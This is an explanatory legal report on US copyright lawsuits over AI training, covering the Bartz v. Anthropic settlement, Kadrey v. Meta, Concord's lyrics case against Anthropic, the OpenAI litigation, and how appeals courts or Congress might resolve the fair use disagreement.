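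The ruling on the library was also less final than some reports suggest. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters story, says that Judge Alsup found Anthropic had violated the authors' rights. His language was that strong, but formally he only denied Anthropic's request for judgment, since the authors had made no request of their own. He later wrote that they had a strong case but that "success is not assured".

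### Why Judge Chhabria judged the downloads by their purpose

The *Kadrey* plaintiffs argued that Meta's downloads were piracy and therefore could not be fair use. Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said this begged the question, because a fair use analysis is meant to decide whether the copying was unlawful. He accepted that downloading a book is a different use from copying it during training, but held that a judge must consider the download in light of its ultimate purpose. He cited Judge Alsup's order in *Bartz* as taking the contrary view.

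Judge Chhabria gave the example of a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries. He thought such a download would almost certainly be fair use.

The authors also claimed that Meta had downloaded some copies for purposes other than training. Judge Chhabria considered Meta's trial download of LibGen a reasonable first step towards training. Meta had compared later downloads with publishers' catalogues, but the authors conceded that it had trained on those downloads too. Two Meta employees said they knew of no downloads for unrelated purposes. Chhabria added that a few unused copies would not have changed the result, because fair use does not require making as few copies as possible.

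The outcomes differed partly because the evidence did. Anthropic also kept its library for uses other than training, whereas the evidence in *Kadrey* tied Meta's downloads to training. On those facts, the same judge could rule against Anthropic and for Meta without being inconsistent.

The judges would probably still disagree about a developer that pirates books purely for training. Judge Chhabria is right that calling a download piracy does not settle whether it is fair use. But Judge Alsup's doubt does not depend on that label. He asked why a company needed to pirate books it could have bought. Judge Chhabria never fully answered this. He admitted that the researcher in his example would have more trouble than Meta finding the books elsewhere, and the Google Books decision he cited involved library books.

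The weak point in Judge Alsup's position is that authors may gain little when a company obtains their books lawfully. If Anthropic had bought a used copy of each book in 2021, the authors would have earned nothing, and the company would have trained the same models.

The judges also disagreed about the lost sales. Judge Alsup considered what would happen if everyone with a fair use in mind took books for free, which would ruin publishers. Judge Chhabria considered only "isolated sales to AI developers", which are few because each developer needs only one copy of a book. The fourth factor covers widespread conduct of the same sort, but it doesn't specify how broadly a judge should describe that conduct. Judge Chhabria's narrower description fits the facts of *Kadrey* better, though it is hard to see why only AI developers should benefit from it.

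### When the source would matter to Judge Chhabria

Judge Chhabria also rejected Meta's claim that its use of shadow libraries was irrelevant. That use might matter because it could show bad faith. The Supreme Court has doubted whether bad faith has any role in fair use, while an older Ninth Circuit decision requires good faith. Judge Chhabria thought a copier's morals had little bearing on whether the copy would replace the original, and that bad faith would not have changed the result. Judge Alsup did not rely on bad faith either, although Anthropic accepted for the purposes of its motion that it had acted in bad faith.

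Judge Chhabria was more concerned about whether Meta had helped the shadow libraries. If its visits brought them advertising revenue, for example, Meta would have helped other people get books without paying, which could count against it under the first and fourth factors. The concern was serious because a New York court had found LibGen liable for wilful infringement in 2017, and prosecutors had charged Z-Library's founders in 2022.

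The authors had no evidence that Meta had helped the shadow libraries. Their lawyer suggested at the hearing that Meta's example would make the libraries more respectable, but conceded that nothing in the record showed this. One of Meta's experts had testified that Meta had probably contributed bandwidth and processing power to the BitTorrent network, depending on its settings. Judge Chhabria saw no sign that this had helped the libraries, and he noted a report that books made up less than 1% of torrented files.

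That figure is weak support because it comes from a 2010 article and describes the whole network. People who torrent a file exchange pieces of that same file, so anything Meta uploaded while downloading LibGen would have gone to someone else downloading LibGen, regardless of how many films other people were sharing.

### The claim that Meta uploaded books

Judge Chhabria's fair use ruling covered only Meta's reproduction of the books, and uploading them would involve the separate right to distribute copies. The authors argued that Meta must have uploaded at least some of what it torrented, since it had left leeching on, and that it had done so to keep its downloads fast. Meta answered that even if it had uploaded something, this did not prove it had uploaded any of their books. It also said the issue had come up too recently for it to gather evidence.

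Meta's defence of its downloads would be harder to apply to uploads, because sending part of a book to someone else does not train a model. Meta could argue that it had to upload to get the training data, and Judge Chhabria left some room for that argument. But he pointed to testimony that users could change the software's settings so that it was not always uploading.

He called the evidence incomplete and set a hearing for 11 July 2025 to discuss how to proceed. The claim seems to have stayed open for at least another year. In June 2026 the authors asked for permission to appeal against the fair use ruling. They would not have needed permission if the whole case had ended.

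### The class action against Anthropic

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup's ruling on the library led to a much larger case. The three authors had proposed two classes, one for owners of pirated books and another for owners of books that Anthropic had bought, scanned and used in training. Alsup certified a class for pirated books in the summer of 2025. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out who belongs to it.

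The class covers people and companies that own the reproduction rights in a book Anthropic downloaded from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror. The book must have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. Its owner must have registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before the download or within three months of publication. A later opinion in the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, notes that these limits allow owners to seek statutory damages for every work in the class.

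Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, many of them duplicates, but the limits left a list of 482,460 works. Books3 is not covered, which excludes Anthropic's only pirated copy of *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, by Kirk Wallace Johnson, one of the three authors who brought the case.

### What the damages could have been

Statutory damages let a copyright owner collect a sum for each infringed work without proving financial loss. The court can normally award between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic would have struggled to deny wilfulness, since Mann had known the books were pirated. The table shows what several possible awards per work would total across the 482,460 works on the list.

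| Award per work | Total | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $362 million | The ordinary minimum |
| $3,109 | $1.5 billion | The settlement, before fees and costs |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion | The maximum without wilfulness |
| $150,000 | $72.4 billion | The maximum for wilful infringement |

The settlement is about four times the minimum statutory damages and 2% of the maximum. Reuters put the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*, Anthropic said it had faced "inordinate pressure" to settle and avoid a bill of more than $1 trillion. Both figures are too high for the final list of works. Damages of $1 trillion would require about 6.7 million works at the maximum rate, which is close to the number of copies Anthropic downloaded but almost fourteen times the number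 of works in the class.

Even so, the maximum damages of $72.4 billion explain why Anthropic settled. An award of just 5% of that, or $7,500 a work, would have cost the company $3.6 billion.

Some class members instead complained that $1.5 billion was too little. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Judge Alsup retired, answered that they might have won nothing at trial. Anthropic had also asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification, a request still pending when the parties settled. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), she added that a multi-billion-dollar verdict would also have carried risks, because constitutional due process may limit very large combined awards. Her answer is persuasive for most owners, who could not have afforded to sue alone.

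### The settlement's terms and payments

Judge Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025, and Judge Martínez-Olguín gave it final approval on 20 July 2026. Besides paying, Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two shadow libraries and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to preserve them.

Class members give up their claims over Anthropic's copying of the listed works up to 25 August 2025, including copying for training as well as the piracy. They can still sue over anything Claude produces and over any future conduct. Owners of works not on the list give up no claims.

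Courthouse News reports that one writer objected at the May 2026 hearing because the list counts each copyright registration as one work, even though some of her registrations cover 40 novels. Judge Martínez-Olguín overruled such objections, reasoning that the settlement releases only claims over listed works. The writer can therefore still sue over an omitted novel, but she would have to pay for the lawsuit herself.

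By April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. Claimants share the whole fund, less fees and expenses, so fewer claims would have meant larger payments. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that participation in class actions is usually very poor, and that some people had expected much more than $3,000 a work. Judge Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.6 million. After those fees and about $15 million in administrative costs, the fund would pay roughly $3,140 for each work claimed by April.

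According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were due to go out in the week of 23 November 2026. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they went out that week, at $2,203.56 a work for nearly 450,000 works. By default, the author and publisher of a traditionally published book split the money equally, so the author's first payment would be about $1,100. The rest depends on Anthropic's last $450 million instalment, which was due within 30 days of the company going public in November, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms left out of the fee award have appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but the appeal concerns only the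 lawyers' share.

Before the settlement, Judge Alsup had held that the training was lawful, and the claim still heading for trial concerned the library. Press accounts still often describe the settlement as payment for training. Fortune (2026), for example, reports that Anthropic is paying because it used pirated books to train Claude. According to the Authors Guild, Anthropic says that none of its commercially released models trained on any part of the LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror collections. Judge Alsup wrote in his order that the company trained various models on parts of both. Both can be true if those models were never released commercially.

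Anthropic has exaggerated in the other direction. After the final approval, its deputy general counsel said that Judge Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today", but the ruling is one trial judge's decision.

### How other authors can use the piracy argument

Owners of 1,802 works opted out of the settlement, and some of them have sued Anthropic separately. Claims Journal reported that those lawsuits were still pending in July 2026. At the settlement's rate, the owners of all 1,802 works would have received about $5.6 million before fees. The maximum damages for wilful infringement of those works would be $270 million, but the owners could also lose and get nothing.

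The piracy argument appeals to authors because it avoids the problem that defeated the *Kadrey* plaintiffs. An author who is eligible for statutory damages can collect them without proving lost sales. If a judge follows Alsup, evidence that a developer kept pirated books for general use may be enough to defeat fair use for those copies. The author would need to show more if the judge follows Chhabria: that the developer downloaded books for something other than training, helped the shadow libraries or uploaded books to other people. Much of this evidence is in the developer's records, so authors will have to obtain it through the courts.

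The settlement creates no legal rule, but it shows what one company would pay to avoid a trial against a certified class. The Authors Guild says it establishes that downloading books from pirate sites on an industrial scale "carries a hefty price tag", but thirteen authors suing for themselves, as in *Kadrey*, cannot threaten a developer with damages on nearly half a million works. Authors who failed to register their books in time usually cannot claim statutory damages, so they would have to prove their losses, which may be no more than the price of one copy.

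The argument also works better against past conduct than against future training. A developer following Judge Alsup's order can buy its books, scan them and destroy the paper copies. An author who objects to the training itself would then have to rely on market harm or infringing output.

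## How the disagreement could be settled

Neither Judge Alsup nor Judge Chhabria could overrule the other, but the Ninth Circuit could choose between their views for every federal trial court in the western states. The Supreme Court could do the same for the whole country, and Congress could change the law. The law firm Skadden's note *Fair Use and AI Training* (July 2025) predicted summary judgment rulings, then appeals, then probably a Supreme Court decision.

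An appeals court normally hears a case only after the trial judge enters a final judgment, which ends the whole case. An interlocutory appeal comes earlier, but the trial judge must first certify in writing that the order involves a controlling question of law, that there are substantial grounds for disagreeing about the answer, and that an immediate appeal may end the litigation sooner. The appeals court can still refuse to hear the appeal. The Ninth Circuit tells judges to use this procedure sparingly.

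### Why *Bartz* is unlikely to supply the answer

Anthropic asked Judge Alsup in July 2025 for permission to file an interlocutory appeal. According to IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Asks Judge Alsup’s Permission to File Interlocutory Appeal* (2025), the company cited the *Kadrey* ruling as evidence of a split and wanted the Ninth Circuit's guidance before any trial over its pirated library.

Judge Alsup refused in August. He explained that Anthropic had lost on the library because it gave him a "one-sided and sanitized version" of how it had downloaded and used the books, as quoted in a later court filing (Meta, 2026). He said Anthropic could offer better evidence at trial, where a jury would find the facts he needed to decide fair use.

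The parties settled the same month, so class members can no longer use *Bartz* to challenge the ruling on training. Authors who opted out can raise the same questions in their own lawsuits, but other judges will hear those cases on new evidence.

Judge Bibas was more willing to allow an early appeal in *Ross*. Sheppard Mullin's *Court Grants Interlocutory Appeal on AI Fair Use Issue* reports that he remained confident in his ruling but recognized that the disputed issues could "change the shape of the trial". He certified the fair use question even though it depends heavily on the facts, so judges have some room to ask an appeals court for help.

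### The *Kadrey* authors' request

In June 2026, the *Kadrey* authors asked Judge Chhabria for permission to appeal early to the Ninth Circuit. The request covered only the downloads, although Law360 describes it as a request to appeal the ruling on training. It asked whether downloading books from shadow libraries can be fair use if the downloader then uses them for a transformative purpose. MLex's *Authors seek to appeal US ruling* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs calling this a "pivotal question of law that no court of appeals has addressed". They reserved the right to appeal the rest of the ruling later, including the part on market dilution. The narrow question made tactical sense because Judge Alsup's order supports authors on piracy but would hurt them on training and dilution.

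Meta replied that the rulings did not really conflict. It said the authors were relying on Judge Alsup's dicta about piracy for training and had left out the sentence in which he declined to decide the case on that rule. Meta also complained that the authors had waited almost a year and were sending the Ninth Circuit an easy question while holding back harder ones, such as dilution.

Meta was right about Judge Alsup's order, but it had changed its position. In July 2025 it had argued that an early appeal made sense if the rest of the case was paused. Meta said it changed its position because four newer cases over Llama were before the same judge and the authors had chosen not to seek a pause in their remaining claims.

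Judge Chhabria had already warned the authors that the Ninth Circuit seldom accepts interlocutory appeals, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). By early July he had denied their request to seek one, in a short order that ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduces in *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors’ motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026). He expected a final judgment soon in at least one of his Meta cases and wanted the Ninth Circuit to receive all the important questions in a "tidy package". The Ninth Circuit never considered the request because it can do so only after the trial judge certifies the order.

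Meta had told Judge Chhabria that downloading was "not a close question" on the facts of the case. He called the issue "a difficult one" and wrote that "Judge Alsup's opinion makes a good point". He did not withdraw his own ruling, but seems less sure of it than he was in 2025.

### The growing group of cases against Meta

The appeal may take longer than Judge Chhabria suggested. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that he will not hear summary judgment motions until 25 February 2027 on the claim that Meta uploaded books. The *Ross* appeal took more than a year, so a Ninth Circuit decision in *Kadrey* before 2028 looks unlikely. One of the newer cases could be decided on appeal first.

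An appeal in *Kadrey* might also leave the dilution question unanswered. The authors offered almost no evidence of dilution, so the Ninth Circuit could rule for Meta on that ground without deciding whether dilution counts as market harm. The newer cases are more likely to answer the question, because Meta says that plaintiffs in some of them are pursuing the dilution theory. Those plaintiffs include Entrepreneur Media, which publishes business magazines and guides. People read such works mainly for information, so they may fit Judge Chhabria's theory better than Junot Díaz's fiction did.

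The scientific publisher Elsevier sued Meta in New York, but ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta* reports that a judge there granted Meta's request to move the case to California. In New York, Elsevier could have relied on *Texaco* as binding precedent to support a claim for lost training fees, but the California case will probably go to Judge Chhabria, who has already rejected such claims. Any appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit instead of the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York.

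Two law firms have filed five nearly identical lawsuits against Meta on behalf of 292 authors, and say they will eventually represent 1,000. These suits do not depend on class certification, and Meta says Judge Chhabria has doubts about certifying a class in *Kadrey*. In one, the novelist Jacqueline Winspear and 59 other authors also object to Meta's newer Muse models and allege that Meta scanned physical books. Judge Chhabria may therefore have to decide whether he agrees with Judge Alsup on scanning, a question that did not come up in *Kadrey*.

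### Song lyrics in *Concord v. Anthropic*

Judge Eumi Lee, of the same district court, is the first judge since the 2025 rulings to hold a hearing on whether AI training is fair use. The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026) reports that Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics, including some by Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys. The case covers 499 songs. Judge Lee heard argument in the case on 21 and 30 October 2026, and no report of a ruling had appeared by early December.

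The biggest difference from the 2025 cases is the evidence about output. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) says Claude reproduced the publishers' lyrics for users who asked for them, and sometimes for users who asked for something else. It also says Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers contend that Anthropic added copyright safeguards only after they sued.

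If the publishers prove all this, Judge Alsup's reasoning will be hard to apply, because it depended on Claude's users receiving no infringing text. A company that trains a model to supply lyrics on request has much the same purpose as a licensed lyrics website. A song's full lyrics also fit in a single answer, so a user could easily read them there instead of on a licensed site.

Anthropic denies that it meant Claude to reproduce lyrics and says it used them to teach the model patterns in language. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic also argues that users, not the company, cause any lyric outputs. This argument is about who made the copy, because a defendant is directly liable only for copying it causes itself.

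In April 2026 the publishers tried to drop their two claims for secondary liability, which could have made Anthropic liable for its users' infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026) says that the resulting complications, along with two related lawsuits, delayed the hearing from July to October. Dropping the claims is risky because, if Judge Lee decides that users made the copies, the publishers could lose their claims about output without a ruling on fair use.

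On market harm, the publishers argue that Claude's copies replace licensed sources of their lyrics, that AI-written lyrics dilute the market, and that Anthropic has undermined the market for training licences. The first argument, which was missing from the 2025 cases, is the least controversial because it concerns people reading copied text instead of the original.

They also have better evidence for dilution than the *Kadrey* authors had. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that, according to their lawyer, Claude received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months.

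But a request for lyrics isn't necessarily a lost sale, because someone who asks for a funny verse for a birthday card may never have considered paying a songwriter. Judge Chhabria would also want to know whether Claude would write worse lyrics if Anthropic had trained it without copyrighted ones, and the figure cannot show that. Judge Lee asked the publishers to explain how Claude's lyric writing threatens demand for their songs, and Anthropic's lawyer said the publishers had identified no specific market harm from any language model.

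Judge Lee may also be sceptical about training fees. In March 2025 she refused the publishers an injunction, saying they wanted her to "define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" while fair use remained unsettled (Brittain, 2025). Her remark resembles Judge Chhabria's objection that claims for lost fees are circular, although she was not deciding fair use at the time.

Her remarks at the October hearings do not show how she will rule. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she appeared open to Anthropic's defence at the first hearing and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. At the second, Law360 reports, she was frustrated at not getting clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

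She had also asked how to "slice and dice" the case, so she might rule separately on training, copied lyrics and new lyrics. That could settle whether infringing output makes the training unlawful or only makes the developer liable for the output, a question Judge Alsup left open. But her answer would still be a trial judge's opinion until the Ninth Circuit reviewed it.

Music publishers later filed a separate lawsuit over more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November 2026 a judge dismissed claims in it against Anthropic and its chief executive, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. The dismissal does not decide the earlier case over 499 songs.

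### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The litigation before Judge Stein combines lawsuits by book authors and news publishers, including The New York Times. The newspaper's December 2023 complaint gave examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI answered that the Times had manipulated its prompts to get those passages. In October 2025, Judge Stein allowed authors to pursue a claim that ChatGPT's output infringed their books, citing ChatGPT's detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. At that stage he had to assume the authors' allegations were true, so he did not find that OpenAI had infringed.

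These allegations again distinguish the case from *Bartz*. The evidence of market harm is less settled. The book authors have had to give up the study of Amazon sales that might have helped them prove dilution. The news publishers can argue that people read a chatbot's answer instead of an article, and Judge Chhabria thought this kind of plaintiff might have a stronger case.

A summary judgment decision in the OpenAI suit is unlikely in 2026. *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that Judge Stein moved the deadline for the final briefs to 6 November without setting a hearing date.

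In its October brief to him, the Copyright Alliance accused OpenAI and Microsoft of trying to "extract categorical holdings where there are none" from earlier fair use cases. The criticism is fair if the companies treat *Kadrey* as a general approval of training, but less fair for *Bartz*, where the ruling on training depended much less on gaps in the plaintiffs' evidence.

Judge Stein must follow *Texaco* and *TVEyes*, so he could disagree with both San Francisco judges about lost licence fees without rejecting their view that training is transformative.

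### What each appeal could decide

The cases raise different combinations of the disputed points. The table shows which points an appeals court could decide in each case if the parties do not settle.

| Possible appeal | Points the court could decide | What might prevent a full answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Kadrey* (Ninth Circuit) | Whether training is transformative, whether lost training fees count, and whether the pirated downloads were fair | The court could reject dilution for lack of evidence |
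| Newer Meta cases (Ninth Circuit) | The same points, and whether dilution counts | The plaintiffs still have to produce evidence of dilution |
| *Concord* (Ninth Circuit) | Whether training is transformative, whether dilution and lost fees count, and how infringing output affects fair use | The court could decide the case on copied lyrics alone |
| OpenAI litigation (Second Circuit) | Whether training is transformative, whether dilution and lost fees count, and how infringing output and pirated sources affect fair use | The decision would not bind courts in California |

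The best prospect for resolving the disagreement about dilution is an appeal in which authors or publishers have good evidence of lost sales but the model has produced no infringing output. The court could not then rule for the developer just because the evidence was thin, or against it just because the model's output had copied something. One of the newer Meta cases might fit this description better than *Concord* does.

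### A conflict that reaches the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases, and often takes one because appeals courts have disagreed about the same legal question. Appeals courts have not yet disagreed about generative AI. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross over a search tool that did not generate text, and neither the Second nor the Ninth Circuit has ruled on training a language model.

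A conflict could arise if the Ninth Circuit held that only infringing output causes market harm and the Second Circuit counted dilution. The same model could then be lawful in San Francisco and unlawful in New York, and the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to intervene. Other appeals courts may also become involved. *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) lists a Massachusetts case against the AI music company Suno, alongside California cases against Nvidia and Stability AI. Most of the listed cases had already been delayed at least once.

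Even an important copyright dispute can end without a Supreme Court ruling, as the Google Books case did in 2016 when the Court refused to hear the authors' appeal. A ruling can also take a long time. *Oracle* began in 2010, and the Court decided it in 2021.

If the Court takes a case on AI training, the federal government will probably support the developer. The Justice Department defended training and argued against the dilution theory in its September 2026 statement of interest in the OpenAI litigation. The government uses a statement of interest to give a court its position in a case to which it is not a party, and the judge is free to disagree.

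Ross, an AI developer that had copied from a direct competitor, cited the government's statement supporting AI training to the Third Circuit and still lost.

### What Congress could do

Congress has amended the fair use statute in response to court rulings before. In 1992, after appeals court decisions had made biographers wary of quoting unpublished letters, it added a sentence to section 107 saying that a work's unpublished status does not by itself rule out fair use. Congress could similarly specify whether AI training is fair use, or whether competition from non-infringing works counts as market harm.

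A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in July 2025 would largely bypass the fair use dispute. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue companies that use their copyrighted works to train AI without their express consent. Because this would be a new claim, separate from copyright infringement, a developer probably could not defeat it by showing that training was fair use.

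The more modest TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced the same month, would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had trained on their works. That would help authors gather evidence, but courts would still have to decide whether the training was fair use. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

Congress could also create a compulsory licence, which lets people use a work for a set fee without the owner's permission. Musicians already use one to record cover versions of songs. Under a similar licence for training, authors could receive payment without proving lost sales, and developers would not have to negotiate with millions of owners. However, authors would lose the right to refuse, and Congress or an agency would have to set the fee.

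A new statute might not resolve the pending lawsuits. Courts presume that a statute does not change liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly says it does, and the developers in those cases have already copied the books.
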